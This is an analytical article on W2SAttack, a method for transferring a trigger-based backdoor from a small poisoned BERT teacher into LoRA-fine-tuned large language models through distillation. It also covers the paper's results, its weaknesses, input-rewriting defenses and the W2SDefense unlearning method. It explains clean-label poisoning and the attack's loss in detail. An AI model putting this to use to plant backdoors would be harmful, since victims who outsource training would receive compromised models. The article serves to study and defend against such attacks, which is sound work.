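# W2SAttack: passing a backdoor from a small poisoned model to a large language model

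## Backdoors, low-cost fine-tuning and the problem the paper addresses

W2SAttack, short for "weak-to-strong attack", is a technique for planting a hidden behavior in a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots and many text classifiers. A small, "weak" model learns the behavior first and then acts as the larger model's teacher. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) presented the technique in *Weak-to-Strong Backdoor Attack for Large Language Models* because they had found that such behaviors seemed hard to plant when the larger model is trained with the low-cost methods now in common use. They say they published it to expose a weakness that developers should know about.

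The paper has four versions on the preprint server arXiv, each with a different title. In the first, from September 2024, the authors called their training technique "contrastive" distillation. In the fourth, from July 2025, they renamed the method FAKD, for "feature alignment-enhanced knowledge distillation". The paper does not seem to have been published at a conference or in a journal, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* cites the preprint.

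### A backdoor in a sentiment classifier

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker wants it to answer "negative" whenever a review contains a certain nonsense word, even if the review is favorable, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker adds the word to some of the training reviews and makes sure those reviews are labeled "negative". If the model learns this association, it has a backdoor. The nonsense word is the trigger, and "negative" is the target label. A trigger can also be a whole sentence, a particular sentence structure, or the wording of the prompt around the review.

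Two numbers describe how well this has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggered test inputs that get the target label) ÷ (all triggered test inputs).

Experimenters usually calculate the attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. If they put the trigger, a nonsense word, into 1,000 positive reviews and the model labels 990 of them negative, the ASR is 99%. A model with no backdoor still scores a few percent, because it misclassifies some positive reviews anyway. Clean accuracy (CA) is ordinary accuracy on reviews without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR without lowering CA, since a drop might prompt the owner to examine the model more closely.

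An attacker can make the poisoned reviews carry the target label in two ways. The first is to add the trigger to positive reviews and change their labels to "negative", but anyone who reads these examples can see that the labels are false. The second, clean-label poisoning, is to add the trigger only to reviews that are already negative, so every label stays true. This is harder to spot, but it is also harder for the model to learn from, because the model can predict the label from the review's negative wording and ignore the trigger. In a relabeled positive review, only the trigger accounts for the label. Zhao and colleagues work mainly with clean labels.

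### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Few people train an LLM from scratch. It is more common to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Memory is the main constraint, because the hardware must store each parameter along with its gradient and, with the usual optimizers, two running averages.

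Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of this by freezing the model and training only a small set of numbers. The best-known variety is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For each chosen weight matrix W it adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

W' = W + AB

If W has m rows and n columns, then A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns, where r is a small number called the rank. With m = n = 2,000, W contains four million numbers. Training changes only A and B, which at rank 8 together contain 32,000 numbers, less than one percent as many.

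Knowledge distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one, because the small model takes less compute to run. The small model, called the student, learns to reproduce the large model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to the possible answers before they become probabilities. The large model is called the teacher, and several groups had already found that a backdoor in the teacher can pass to the student. W2SAttack instead uses a small teacher and large students. The teacher is BERT, an older language model small enough for the attacker to fine-tune in full, and the students are LLMs with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, which learn through LoRA.

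### The attacker's position

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, a victim who lacks the computing power to fine-tune an LLM outsources the job to the attacker, who controls both the training data and the training process. The attacker wants the attack success rate (ASR) under parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) to be about as high as it would be under full fine-tuning, and clean accuracy (CA) to stay unchanged.

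Zhao and colleagues say an attacker would use PEFT because full fine-tuning takes too many resources as models grow. Memory limits a small laboratory, but it would hardly limit a firm that sells training, and the victim outsourced the work precisely because the attacker has the hardware. A common rule of thumb is that full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which comes to over 100 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards that Zhao and colleagues used hold 48 gigabytes each.

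The W2SAttack paper also lists the extra compute needed for the teacher among its limitations. BERT is so much smaller than the students that this addition is probably minor next to full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack therefore likely still takes less compute than full fine-tuning, though more than LoRA alone.

A more natural reason for PEFT would be that the victim does the training and chooses PEFT to save computing resources. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on defense with the same first and last authors, assumes roughly this: the victim buys or downloads training data, or pays outsiders to label it, and that data contains the poison. But an attacker who supplies only data cannot use W2SAttack, because it requires adding a teacher model to the victim's training run. An attacker who controls the training can add the teacher, but could also choose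 a method other than PEFT. The exception is when a client hires out the training but insists on receiving a small LoRA add-on for a model it already runs. That case is plausible, but narrower than the threat model in the paper.

### The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA

To make the case for their method, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, on poisoned versions of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), CR (product reviews) and AG's News (news items in four topics). They tried four existing attacks, each with its own kind of trigger, and compared the results of training the model both ways. The table gives the ASR in percent.

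| Trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | AG's News, full | AG's News, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNet) | 99.23 | 15.51 | 100 | 55.72 | 98.67 | 49.51 |
| Inserted sentence (InSent) | 99.78 | 78.22 | 100 | 47.82 | 96.49 | 75.26 |
| Sentence structure (SynAttack) | 99.01 | 81.08 | 98.54 | 86.25 | 95.93 | 82.30 |
| Prompt (ProAttack) | 99.89 | 37.84 | 99.79 | 29.94 | 82.07 | 65.93 |

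LoRA scores lower every time, but the gap varies widely. It is 84 points for the rare-word trigger on SST-2 and 12 points for the sentence-structure trigger on CR. Three other PEFT methods also did badly with the prompt trigger on SST-2. Prompt-tuning reached 39.93%, prefix-tuning 36.85% and P-tuning 13.64%, compared with 37.84% for LoRA.

Adding poisoned examples has a limited effect on LoRA. On SST-2, full fine-tuning reaches an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% with more than 250 poisoned examples, while LoRA reaches 54.57% with 1,500, over a fifth of the 6,920 training reviews. Training more parameters helps a good deal. At rank 8, LoRA trains 0.12% of OPT's parameters and the rare-word attack succeeds 15.51% of the time. Raising the rank until LoRA trains 3.68% of the parameters increases the ASR to 74.92%. The paper concludes that the few parameters trained at low rank cannot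 learn the link between trigger and label. It also appeals to information-bottleneck theory, which holds that training tends to discard features that contribute little to the prediction.

The result is more surprising because the LoRA model is more accurate on ordinary inputs than the fully fine-tuned one in all twelve comparisons (for example, 95.00% against 94.07% with the rare-word trigger on SST-2). The LoRA model learned to classify film reviews, but the trigger had little effect on its predictions.

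### LoRA or the setup?

It is less clear whether this is true of LoRA in general or only of one way of running it. Zhao and colleagues report a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, together with rank 8 and clean labels. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ is ordinary for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA by the standards of later work. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, found that the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times smaller, for full fine-tuning. At the rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning was 2.06 points ahead. But using the preset rate instead of the best one lowered LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so a good part of that lead may come from the choice of rate.

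The penalty can be much larger. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 averaged 77.6% accuracy at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 66.2% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest rate tested and still two and a half times the one Zhao and colleagues used. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also reports that tuning the rate helps LoRA far more than tuning the batch size, the number of examples per step. By contrast, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives the same scaling law for LoRA and full fine-tuning, in which the right rate is inversely proportional to the model's width, and suggests that a good rate for one might carry over to the other. But the derivation holds for one way of initializing A and B, and showing how rates scale is a weaker result than showing that a given rate is good.

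None of these four papers is about backdoors. Still, the good clean accuracy of the LoRA models doesn't quite rule out a learning rate that was too low. With clean labels, a model that has learned to recognize a negative review from its wording already classifies the poisoned examples correctly, so little error is left to push it toward the trigger. A model that moves in small steps could plausibly stop at about that point. The rank experiment could have the same explanation, since a higher rank can also let the product AB move further in each step, depending on how the software scales it.

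Clean labels explain at most part of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. When Zhao and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned examples, the ASR on SST-2 was 100% with full fine-tuning and 60.84% with LoRA. The figures were 99.79% and 89.19% on CR, and 98.63% and 78.26% on AG's News. The attack on full fine-tuning also becomes less effective when there are few poisoned examples. With only 50 clean-label examples on SST-2, its ASR was 74.26% for the rare-word trigger and 26.51% for the prompt trigger. But 74.26% is still far above the ASR for LoRA with 1,000 examples of the same attack, so the difference between the methods is large at this learning rate.

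The paper's LoRA figures are not very consistent. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, one table gives a LoRA baseline of 64.58% and another gives 9.46%. The baseline involves no teacher, so the two figures should agree unless the model release or the amount of poisoned data differed. The 55-point gap suggests that details of the run matter a great deal. Also, the side-by-side test against full fine-tuning covers only OPT-1.3B, the smallest student.

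The strongest evidence against the idea that PEFT itself prevents backdoors comes from the same group's P2P experiments. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B using LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the earlier rate, without a teacher model. Before any defense, the rare-word attack on SST-2 succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaMA and 99.78% on Qwen, and the prompt attack succeeded in 99.89% and 100%. They had poisoned 2% of the data, or about 140 reviews if the training set was the same size as before. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they report the rank and learning rate only for the defense runs, though the undefended runs probably used the same values. They also describe an attacker who picks examples at random and aligns them with the target label, which sounds more like an attack that changes labels than a clean-label one.

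Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found some support for the difficulty Zhao and colleagues describe. In *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on LLMs, they ran seven attacks through PEFT. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rare-word attack scored 51.50% on SST-2, 27.38% on AG's News and 7.93% on DBpedia, which has fourteen classes. These scores are close to a half, a quarter and a fourteenth. If the benchmark counts test inputs of every class, a model that ignored the trigger would score about the same, which means the backdoor failed. Yet the same attack reached 99% on a set of tweets, and two more elaborate attacks, one with an optimized trigger and one with poisoned instructions, reached 100% on SST-2, also without a teacher. The benchmark does not cover full fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much of any failure is due to PEFT.

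*Look Within or Beyond?* (2026) proves that the solutions PEFT can reach are a strict subset of those full fine-tuning can reach. This limit would explain the gap in the table only if working backdoors lay outside that subset, and the successes in P2P and ELBA-Bench show that for many triggers they lie inside it. The gap is best read as a finding about small clean-label attacks at one low learning rate. Measuring how much of the gap is due to LoRA would require repeating the OPT-1.3B comparison on the same poisoned data, with each method at its own best learning rate.

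## How the poisoned teacher trains the larger model

In the first stage of W2SAttack, the attacker prepares the poisoned teacher. In the second, the attacker trains the student with LoRA on poisoned data, using a loss that favors resemblance to the teacher. Zhao and colleagues say that earlier work on passing backdoors through distillation generally fine-tuned all of the student's parameters. They wanted to know whether the transfer would still work when training can change only a small fraction of them.

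### Preparing the teacher

The attacker fine-tunes all of the teacher's parameters on poisoned data. The training uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The teacher and student share a trigger and target label. In one test the teacher is GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, instead of BERT. Every teacher in the experiments reached an ASR above 95%.

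The teacher also needs an extra part, because the second stage compares its internal representation with the student's. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and computes its answer from the last of them. These lists differ in length from model to model. The common version of BERT uses 768 numbers, while OPT-1.3B uses 2,048. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a linear layer to the teacher:

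H′ = WH + b

Here H is BERT's final hidden state. For OPT, W (unrelated to the W in the LoRA formula) is a matrix with 2,048 rows and 768 columns, and b is a list of 2,048 numbers. The result, H′, is the same length as the student's hidden state, so one can be subtracted from the other.

The attacker trains W and b together with the rest of the teacher and then leaves them fixed. The numbers in H′ are therefore fitted to BERT's own classification of the reviews, and nothing in this stage makes them resemble the numbers OPT would produce. Making the list longer also adds no information. Every H′ lies in a slice of at most 768 dimensions within the larger space, and training later has to move the student's representation toward that slice.

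### The three-part loss

In the second stage each training example passes through both models. The teacher stays as it is, and training adjusts only the student's LoRA matrices, so as to reduce

loss = α · cross-entropy + β · MSE(Fₛ, Fₜ) + γ · mean(‖Hₛ − H′‖²)

where Fₛ and Fₜ are the logits of student and teacher, Hₛ is the student's final hidden state, MSE stands for mean squared error, and α, β and γ are weights that the attacker chooses.

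The cross-entropy term rewards the student for giving a high probability to the label in the training data. It keeps the student accurate on ordinary reviews, and on poisoned ones it can link the trigger to the target label. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning uses only this term.

The distillation term compares the student's logits with the teacher's, so it trains the student to match the teacher's confidence in an answer as well as the answer itself. Because the term applies to every example, it also pushes the student toward BERT's mistakes on ordinary reviews.

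The last term, feature alignment, rewards the student for bringing its final hidden state close to the teacher's, regardless of the answer the student then gives.

Zhao and colleagues set α and β to 1 or 6, and γ, the weight on the alignment term, to only 0.001 or 0.01. Alignment can still be more than a minor part of the loss. If each of the 2,048 numbers in OPT's hidden state differs from the teacher's by 1, the squared distance is 2,048, and at γ = 0.001 the term adds about 2 to the loss. The paper's equation squares the distance, but its pseudocode does not, and without the square the same mismatch adds only about 0.045. The strength of the alignment term in the experiments therefore depends a good deal on which version the code followed.

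When training ends, the teacher has no further role. The victim receives the student alone.

### A worked example

The paper does not explain in detail why copying logits should help with clean labels in particular. The loss suggests a reason, which a small example with invented numbers can show.

Take a negative review that contains the trigger, with "negative" as the target label. The student's logits for (negative, positive) are (2, −2), and the teacher's are (4, −4). The student already gives "negative" a probability of about 98.2%, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.982, or about 0.018. The label provides almost no further push. The mean squared error between the logits is

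[(2 − 4)² + (−2 + 4)²] ÷ 2 = 4

and it still pulls the student toward the teacher. The slopes differ just as much. A small change in either logit alters the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.018 and the logit error at a rate of 2, about 110 times as fast, so the distillation term dominates on this review even if α is 6 and β is 1.

The distillation term changes how much each example influences the direction of a training step. A poisoned review that the student already classifies correctly keeps contributing until the student's logits match the teacher's. A bigger loss does not simply produce bigger steps, because Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, normalizes its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

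The student could reach (4, −4) without learning the backdoor, by reacting more strongly to the review's negative wording. The trigger matters only if it changes the teacher's logits. Suppose the teacher gives (3, −3) to a nearly identical review without the trigger. A student that ignores the trigger must give both reviews the same logits, at best (3.5, −3.5), with an error of 0.25 on each. Only a student that responds to the trigger can bring both errors to zero.

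This argument is an interpretation of the loss, and Zhao and colleagues do not make it. With clean labels, the trigger appears in the student's training data only in reviews that already carry the target label. The logit term can therefore pass on the link between trigger and label only if the trigger shifts the teacher's logits on those reviews too. The teacher's ASR of above 95% does not establish this, because it measures how often the trigger produces the target label when a review's wording points the other way. Comparing the teacher's logits on target-label reviews with and without the trigger would test it. The interpretation is consistent with the ASR staying at about 2% when the teacher is poisoned but the student's data is clean.

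### Removing terms from the loss

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. The figures for the full loss match their main results for the rare-word trigger on OPT-1.3B, so the other rows presumably come from the same setup. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Terms in the loss | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 15.73 | 28.07 | 73.07 |
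| Cross-entropy and alignment | 14.08 | 27.86 | 70.58 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 72.28 | 34.10 | 92.11 |
| All three | 94.94 | 98.75 | 94.11 |

With alignment alone, the attack success rate (ASR) falls slightly on all three datasets. Distillation alone raises the ASR by 57 points on SST-2, 19 on AG's News and only 6 on CR. Adding alignment to distillation raises it by another 23 points on SST-2, 2 on AG's News and 65 on CR.

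Some of these differences may be noise. Cross-entropy alone is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, so the first row should match the LoRA results in the paper's main comparison. It nearly does on SST-2 (15.73% against 15.51%), but on CR the main comparison has 55.72% and the ablation 28.07%, and on AG's News the main comparison has 49.51% and the ablation 73.07%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain these gaps. If two runs of what should be the same method can differ by 24 or 28 points, in either direction, then the 19-point gain from distillation on AG's News and the 23-point gain from alignment on SST-2 could also be noise. The gains from distillation on SST-2 and from alignment on CR are too large for that explanation. The main evidence for including alignment is therefore the result on CR, the smallest of the three datasets, with 2,500 training reviews.

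The three weights were also varied one at a time. The ASR stayed fairly stable as a weight increased and changed sharply only when the weight was zero. This suggests that the exact values matter less than including all three terms.

It is unclear why alignment should work only alongside distillation. Most of what alignment changes may have no effect on the answer. With two labels, the student's prediction depends only on the difference between two logits, which a typical classifier computes from a single direction in the hidden state. The alignment term's effect is spread over all 2,048 numbers, while the distillation term acts directly on the logits. This might explain why alignment fails alone, but not why adding it to distillation raises the ASR on CR from 34% to almost 99%. Feature alignment can also be used for defense. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge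 Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense based on it that is meant to make poisoned models unlearn their backdoors.

### The information-bottleneck argument

Zhao and colleagues also develop their appeal to the information bottleneck into a theoretical argument. On this theory, a good internal representation of a film review keeps the sentiment and drops the actors' names. In symbols, training looks for a representation Z that makes

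I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

as small as possible, where X is the input and Y is the label. I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If half of all reviews are negative and Z always reveals which ones, then I(Z;Y) is one bit. If Z reveals nothing about the label, it is zero. The β here is separate from the weight in the loss. A small β favors discarding information, and a large one favors keeping whatever helps to predict Y.

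The paper draws two corollaries from this. The first is that I(Z;Y) is no higher under PEFT than under full fine-tuning, because a model with few trainable parameters tends not to capture the "non-essential" information in the trigger. The second is that W2SAttack makes I(Z;Y) under PEFT at least as high as it would be without the teacher, because distillation transfers the information about the backdoor in the teacher's representation.

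Neither corollary follows from the principle. The objective doesn't include the number of parameters that training may change, so getting from "few trainable parameters" to "lower I(Z;Y)" needs a further argument, which the paper doesn't give. The second corollary has a similar gap, since the paper doesn't show that a smaller distance between hidden states increases mutual information.

The first corollary also conflicts with the previous paragraph's claim that clean-label triggers do not increase I(Z;Y). That claim is reasonable, since the wording of the review already reveals the label, but it implies that overlooking the trigger cannot reduce I(Z;Y) either. And if training discards whatever is unnecessary for the label, full fine-tuning should discard the trigger too, yet it learned the trigger almost perfectly from the same data. A backdoor's strength depends on how far the trigger changes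 the prediction when the rest of the review stays the same, which the ASR roughly measures and I(Z;Y) does not.

Researchers also dispute whether the principle describes neural networks at all. The paper presents as a theorem that minimizing cross-entropy amounts to minimizing the expression above, but *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes this claim as contested. Its early support came from networks that seemed to compress their inputs during training, but later experiments found such compression only with certain activation functions, such as tanh. Similar networks with the more common ReLU function classified just as well without compression.

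A more basic problem is that an ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input. If no two inputs produce exactly the same representation, then Z identifies the input completely, and I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y), as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note for discrete data such as text. The two sides of each corollary would then be equal, and neither corollary could explain a difference in ASR. However, *Information Bottleneck* (2021) did find compression in the output layer. It avoids the problem by studying quantized networks, whose internal values have limited precision, so that exact calculation is possible.

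An actual derivation about LoRA and backdoors does exist. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, use the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which describes how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. They assume an infinitely wide network and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at a single layer, with the earlier layers identical. In the notation used above for LoRA, with B as the matrix that acts first on the layer's input φ(x), they obtain

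K_LoRA(x, x′) = K_full(x, x′) + φ(x)ᵀ(BᵀB − I)φ(x′)

where I is now the identity matrix. Since B has only r rows, BᵀB covers at most r directions of the input. At the usual small starting values, the added term is zero or negative whenever x and x′ are the same. From this Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to lower accuracy, and their experiments agreed.

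This result supports the direction of the first corollary by a different route and states its assumptions. It also predicts that the difference shrinks as the rank grows, and Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 95.16% when LoRA trains 7.1% of OPT's parameters. But a smaller kernel also slows learning, which a higher learning rate would partly offset. The result is therefore compatible with the suspicion that 2 × 10⁻⁵ was too low for LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies the reverse problem, removing an existing backdoor by fine-tuning, and finds that blaming low rank gives limited insight. It proves that LoRA can override a trigger once the scale of its update passes a threshold.

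The remaining support for the information-bottleneck account comes from two-dimensional plots of the models' features on SST-2. After full fine-tuning, the poisoned reviews form extra clusters. After LoRA alone, only the real classes appear, and after W2SAttack the extra clusters return. So the successful attacks separate triggered reviews from ordinary reviews with the target label in the representation, which can't be seen from the ASR alone. However, the plots do not measure mutual information, and they include W2SAttack only in its complete form. A plot for the run with alignment but no distillation would be more informative, since it could show whether alignment had created the extra cluster without changing the student's answers.

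## Success rates, lost accuracy and defenses

In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, the latest title of the W2SAttack paper, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compare LoRA alone to W2SAttack with a poisoned BERT as teacher. They report results for all 48 combinations of three datasets, four triggers and four students (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). The target label is "negative" for the film and product reviews and "world" for the news items. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four students.

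| Trigger | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, W2SAttack | CR, LoRA | CR, W2SAttack | AG's News, LoRA | AG's News, W2SAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 35.91 | 94.39 | 28.84 | 97.29 | 49.45 | 95.52 |
| Inserted sentence | 49.20 | 97.88 | 56.34 | 97.76 | 69.72 | 93.75 |
| Sentence structure | 80.36 | 91.44 | 85.25 | 91.40 | 78.87 | 98.59 |
| Prompt | 65.32 | 98.65 | 56.80 | 97.66 | 56.46 | 98.16 |

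The attack success rate (ASR) is higher with the teacher than without it in all 48 cases. The smallest gain is about 5 points (Vicuna on CR with the sentence-structure trigger) and the largest is 85 (LLaMA on CR with the rare-word trigger). The two sets of results barely overlap, since the lowest ASR with the teacher is 86.67% and the highest without it is 87.08%.

The method also worked outside this grid. On LLaMA-13B, the largest student, the rare-word ASR rose from 30.36% to 99.45% on SST-2, with similar gains on the other two datasets. With the prompt trigger on OPT, the three other PEFT methods all had ASRs below 40% without a teacher. With a teacher, the ASR was 84.16% under P-tuning, 88.01% under prompt-tuning and 99.34% under prefix-tuning. The teacher doesn't need to be trained on the student's dataset. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned it on IMDB, another set of film reviews, students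 trained on SST-2 still had average ASRs between 93% and 98%. GPT-2 was a somewhat weaker teacher than BERT. With OPT on SST-2, it produced ASRs of 86% to 92%, compared with 92% to almost 100% for BERT.

W2SAttack also raised the attack success rate on two tasks other than classification. The rate rose from 83.97% with LoRA alone to 94.91% in summarizing radiology reports, and from 61.41% to 99.44% on mathematical word problems.

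A teacher also helps when the student is fully fine-tuned. With only 50 poisoned examples on SST-2, it raised OPT's ASR by 73 points to 100% for the prompt trigger, and by 22 points to 96.70% for the rare word. The method therefore seems to help whenever the student learns the trigger only weakly from clean-label examples, as with LoRA at a low learning rate, and probably not just when few parameters are trained.

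### The cost in clean accuracy

W2SAttack barely changes clean accuracy on AG's News. On CR, average accuracy is lower than that of a model trained on clean data by 2.1 points with the rare word, 2.3 with the inserted sentence, 2.6 with the prompt and 3.9 with the sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that the method leaves clean accuracy unaffected.

The paper's supporting figures use different baselines. For the inserted sentence on SST-2, it compares the method with poisoned LoRA and reports a 0.7-point drop in accuracy. For AG's News, it compares the method with the clean model and reports gains of 0.08 points (rare word) and 0.25 points (inserted sentence). Compared with poisoned LoRA, the AG's News results are both small losses. Accuracy is lower with the teacher than with LoRA alone in 38 of the grid's 48 cases. Some loss is expected because the distillation term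 also passes on BERT's mistakes.

A victim might not notice the drop in accuracy on CR. It is equivalent to 16 to 30 of the 775 test reviews, and someone who has outsourced the training has no honestly trained copy to compare with.

### Inconsistencies and missing error bars

Zhao and colleagues also write that the ASR stays above 90% in every setting on AG's News, but Vicuna with the inserted sentence reaches only 86.68%. The conflicting LoRA baselines for LLaMA matter more than this small slip, and they aren't limited to the rare word. The IMDB experiment repeats the LoRA-only results on SST-2, and the ASRs for OPT, Vicuna and Mistral are identical to those in the main results. LLaMA's are all lower, by 55 points for the rare word, 19 for the inserted sentence, 9 for the sentence structure and 23 for the prompt. Presumably Zhao and colleagues ran LLaMA again with something changed, but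 they don't say what.

An earlier version of the paper probably contains a copying error. In its comparison of PEFT methods, the eight full fine-tuning results are the same as those for W2SAttack with four different triggers in the next table. The 2025 version does not include the full fine-tuning row.

None of the tables has error bars, so a reader can't tell how much a result would vary if the same model were trained again. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives some idea of this variation. Lelle used LoRA to plant backdoors in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeated many of the runs with three random seeds. With 22 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Once the backdoor was fully learned, at 25 examples, the standard deviation was at most 2.4 points.

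If the same holds here, most of the W2SAttack figures are fairly stable because they are close to 100%, but most of the LoRA figures are not, because they fall in the middle of the range. The size of any single gain is therefore uncertain, though noise is very unlikely to have produced a gain in all 48 cases.

Lelle's experiment also adds to the doubts about the LoRA baseline. With false labels, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and no teacher, 25 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 100% at rank 16 and 52.8% at rank 8, the rank Zhao and colleagues used.

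### Three defenses that rewrite the input

Zhao and colleagues tested three defenses that leave the model alone and alter the text before the model reads it.

ONION looks for words that don't belong. It uses a separate language model to measure the text's perplexity, which is high when the wording is surprising, and then measures it again with each word removed in turn:

suspicion of a word = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without that word

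ONION deletes a word if removing it makes the text much less surprising. It therefore deletes a nonsense word from a film review but keeps the words of a normal sentence, because removing one of those usually makes the text read worse.

Back-translation translates the input into German and back into English, which may remove a nonsense word or turn an unusual sentence structure into an ordinary one. The meaning mostly survives, and so does a trigger that is a meaningful sentence.

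SCPD makes a more drastic change by paraphrasing the input into a fixed sentence structure. Forcing a review and an extra sentence into one template can distort or drop the extra sentence, but also the words that carry the reviewer's opinion.

The table shows the ASR in percent on SST-2, with clean accuracy in parentheses. The figures without a defense match the main results for the inserted sentence "I watched this 3D movie", except for LLaMA, whose ASR is 90.32% in this table and 99.56% in the main results.

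| Defense | OPT | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.56 (95.17) | 90.32 (96.10) | 92.96 (95.66) | 99.45 (95.33) |
| ONION | 88.22 (81.49) | 97.24 (79.29) | 94.71 (92.97) | 99.77 (75.01) |
| Back-translation | 99.23 (82.59) | 97.36 (91.10) | 99.45 (61.50) | 96.04 (89.79) |
| SCPD | 30.40 (84.40) | 71.37 (81.88) | 50.33 (84.90) | 75.00 (82.54) |

Only SCPD lowers the ASR much, and it also lowers accuracy by 11 to 14 points. In several cells the ASR is higher with a defense than without one. The trigger may not have become stronger in these cases, because the ASR also counts reviews that the model gets wrong because the defense garbled them. After back-translation, Vicuna classifies only 61.5% of ordinary reviews correctly. SST-2 has about as many positive as negative reviews, so if all of these errors were positive reviews labeled negative, about 77% of positive reviews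 would get the target label without a trigger.

By the same reasoning, SCPD may work better on OPT than the 30.4% ASR suggests. At 84.4% accuracy, the model could be mislabeling up to 31% of positive reviews as negative, so ordinary errors could explain the whole ASR and the backdoor might be completely inactive. On the other three students, the ASR is too high for ordinary errors to explain. Running each defense on a model without a backdoor would have shown how much of the ASR comes from garbled text.

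The choice of trigger also favored the attacker, since a fluent sentence is close to the worst case for ONION. In the later W2SDefense paper, Zhao and colleagues tested ONION against ordinary backdoors on SST-2. It reduced the ASR for a rare word from over 90% to between 16% and 22%, but the ASR for the inserted sentence remained at 81% to 93%. ONION therefore probably failed against W2SAttack more because the trigger was a sentence than because the backdoor came from a poisoned teacher.

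This is less clear for back-translation. In the later paper, back-translation lowered the inserted sentence's ASR on Vicuna from 90% to 62% and kept accuracy at 91%, while the W2SAttack version of Vicuna rose to 99% ASR and lost a third of its accuracy. Either W2SAttack's backdoor survives paraphrasing better, or something went wrong in that run.

Zhao and colleagues also propose using several teachers as a defense, but they don't test it. The idea is reasonable. If a student learns from the average logits of three teachers and only one is poisoned, the trigger shifts the average a third as much as it shifts the poisoned teacher's logits. But in the paper's threat model the attacker runs the training, and so would choose the teachers. The defense makes more sense for a developer who trains a model in-house with teachers from outside.

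### Removing a backdoor with a clean teacher

W2SDefense, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, uses nearly the same procedure to remove a backdoor from a large model. The defender fully fine-tunes a clean BERT on clean data for the task, then trains the large model through LoRA on clean data with BERT as its teacher. The loss has the same three parts as in the attack. The main change is that the distillation term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities instead of the squared difference between their logits.

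On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, LLaMA3 still had an ASR of 99.78% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data. With the clean teacher, the ASR was 2.20%, about what a model without a backdoor would score, and clean accuracy fell only from 96.05% to 95.83%. The backdoor was harder to remove on AG's News. The table gives the ASR in percent after LoRA alone and after W2SDefense.

| Trigger, AG's News | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
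|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.60 → 7.07 | 98.00 → 9.33 | 98.53 → 6.80 |
| Inserted sentence | 90.67 → 8.67 | 91.60 → 32.80 | 99.47 → 8.40 |
| Sentence structure | 94.80 → 37.60 | 95.20 → 46.80 | 77.60 → 16.40 |

To explain the result for Vicuna with the sentence-structure trigger, Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlearning is harder when there are more classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rare-word trigger's ASR falls below 10% on the same four topics. A sentence structure may be harder to unlearn because it is spread over the whole text. The SST-2 results can't show whether this is right, because LoRA alone had already reduced the sentence-structure ASR to between 17% and 25%.

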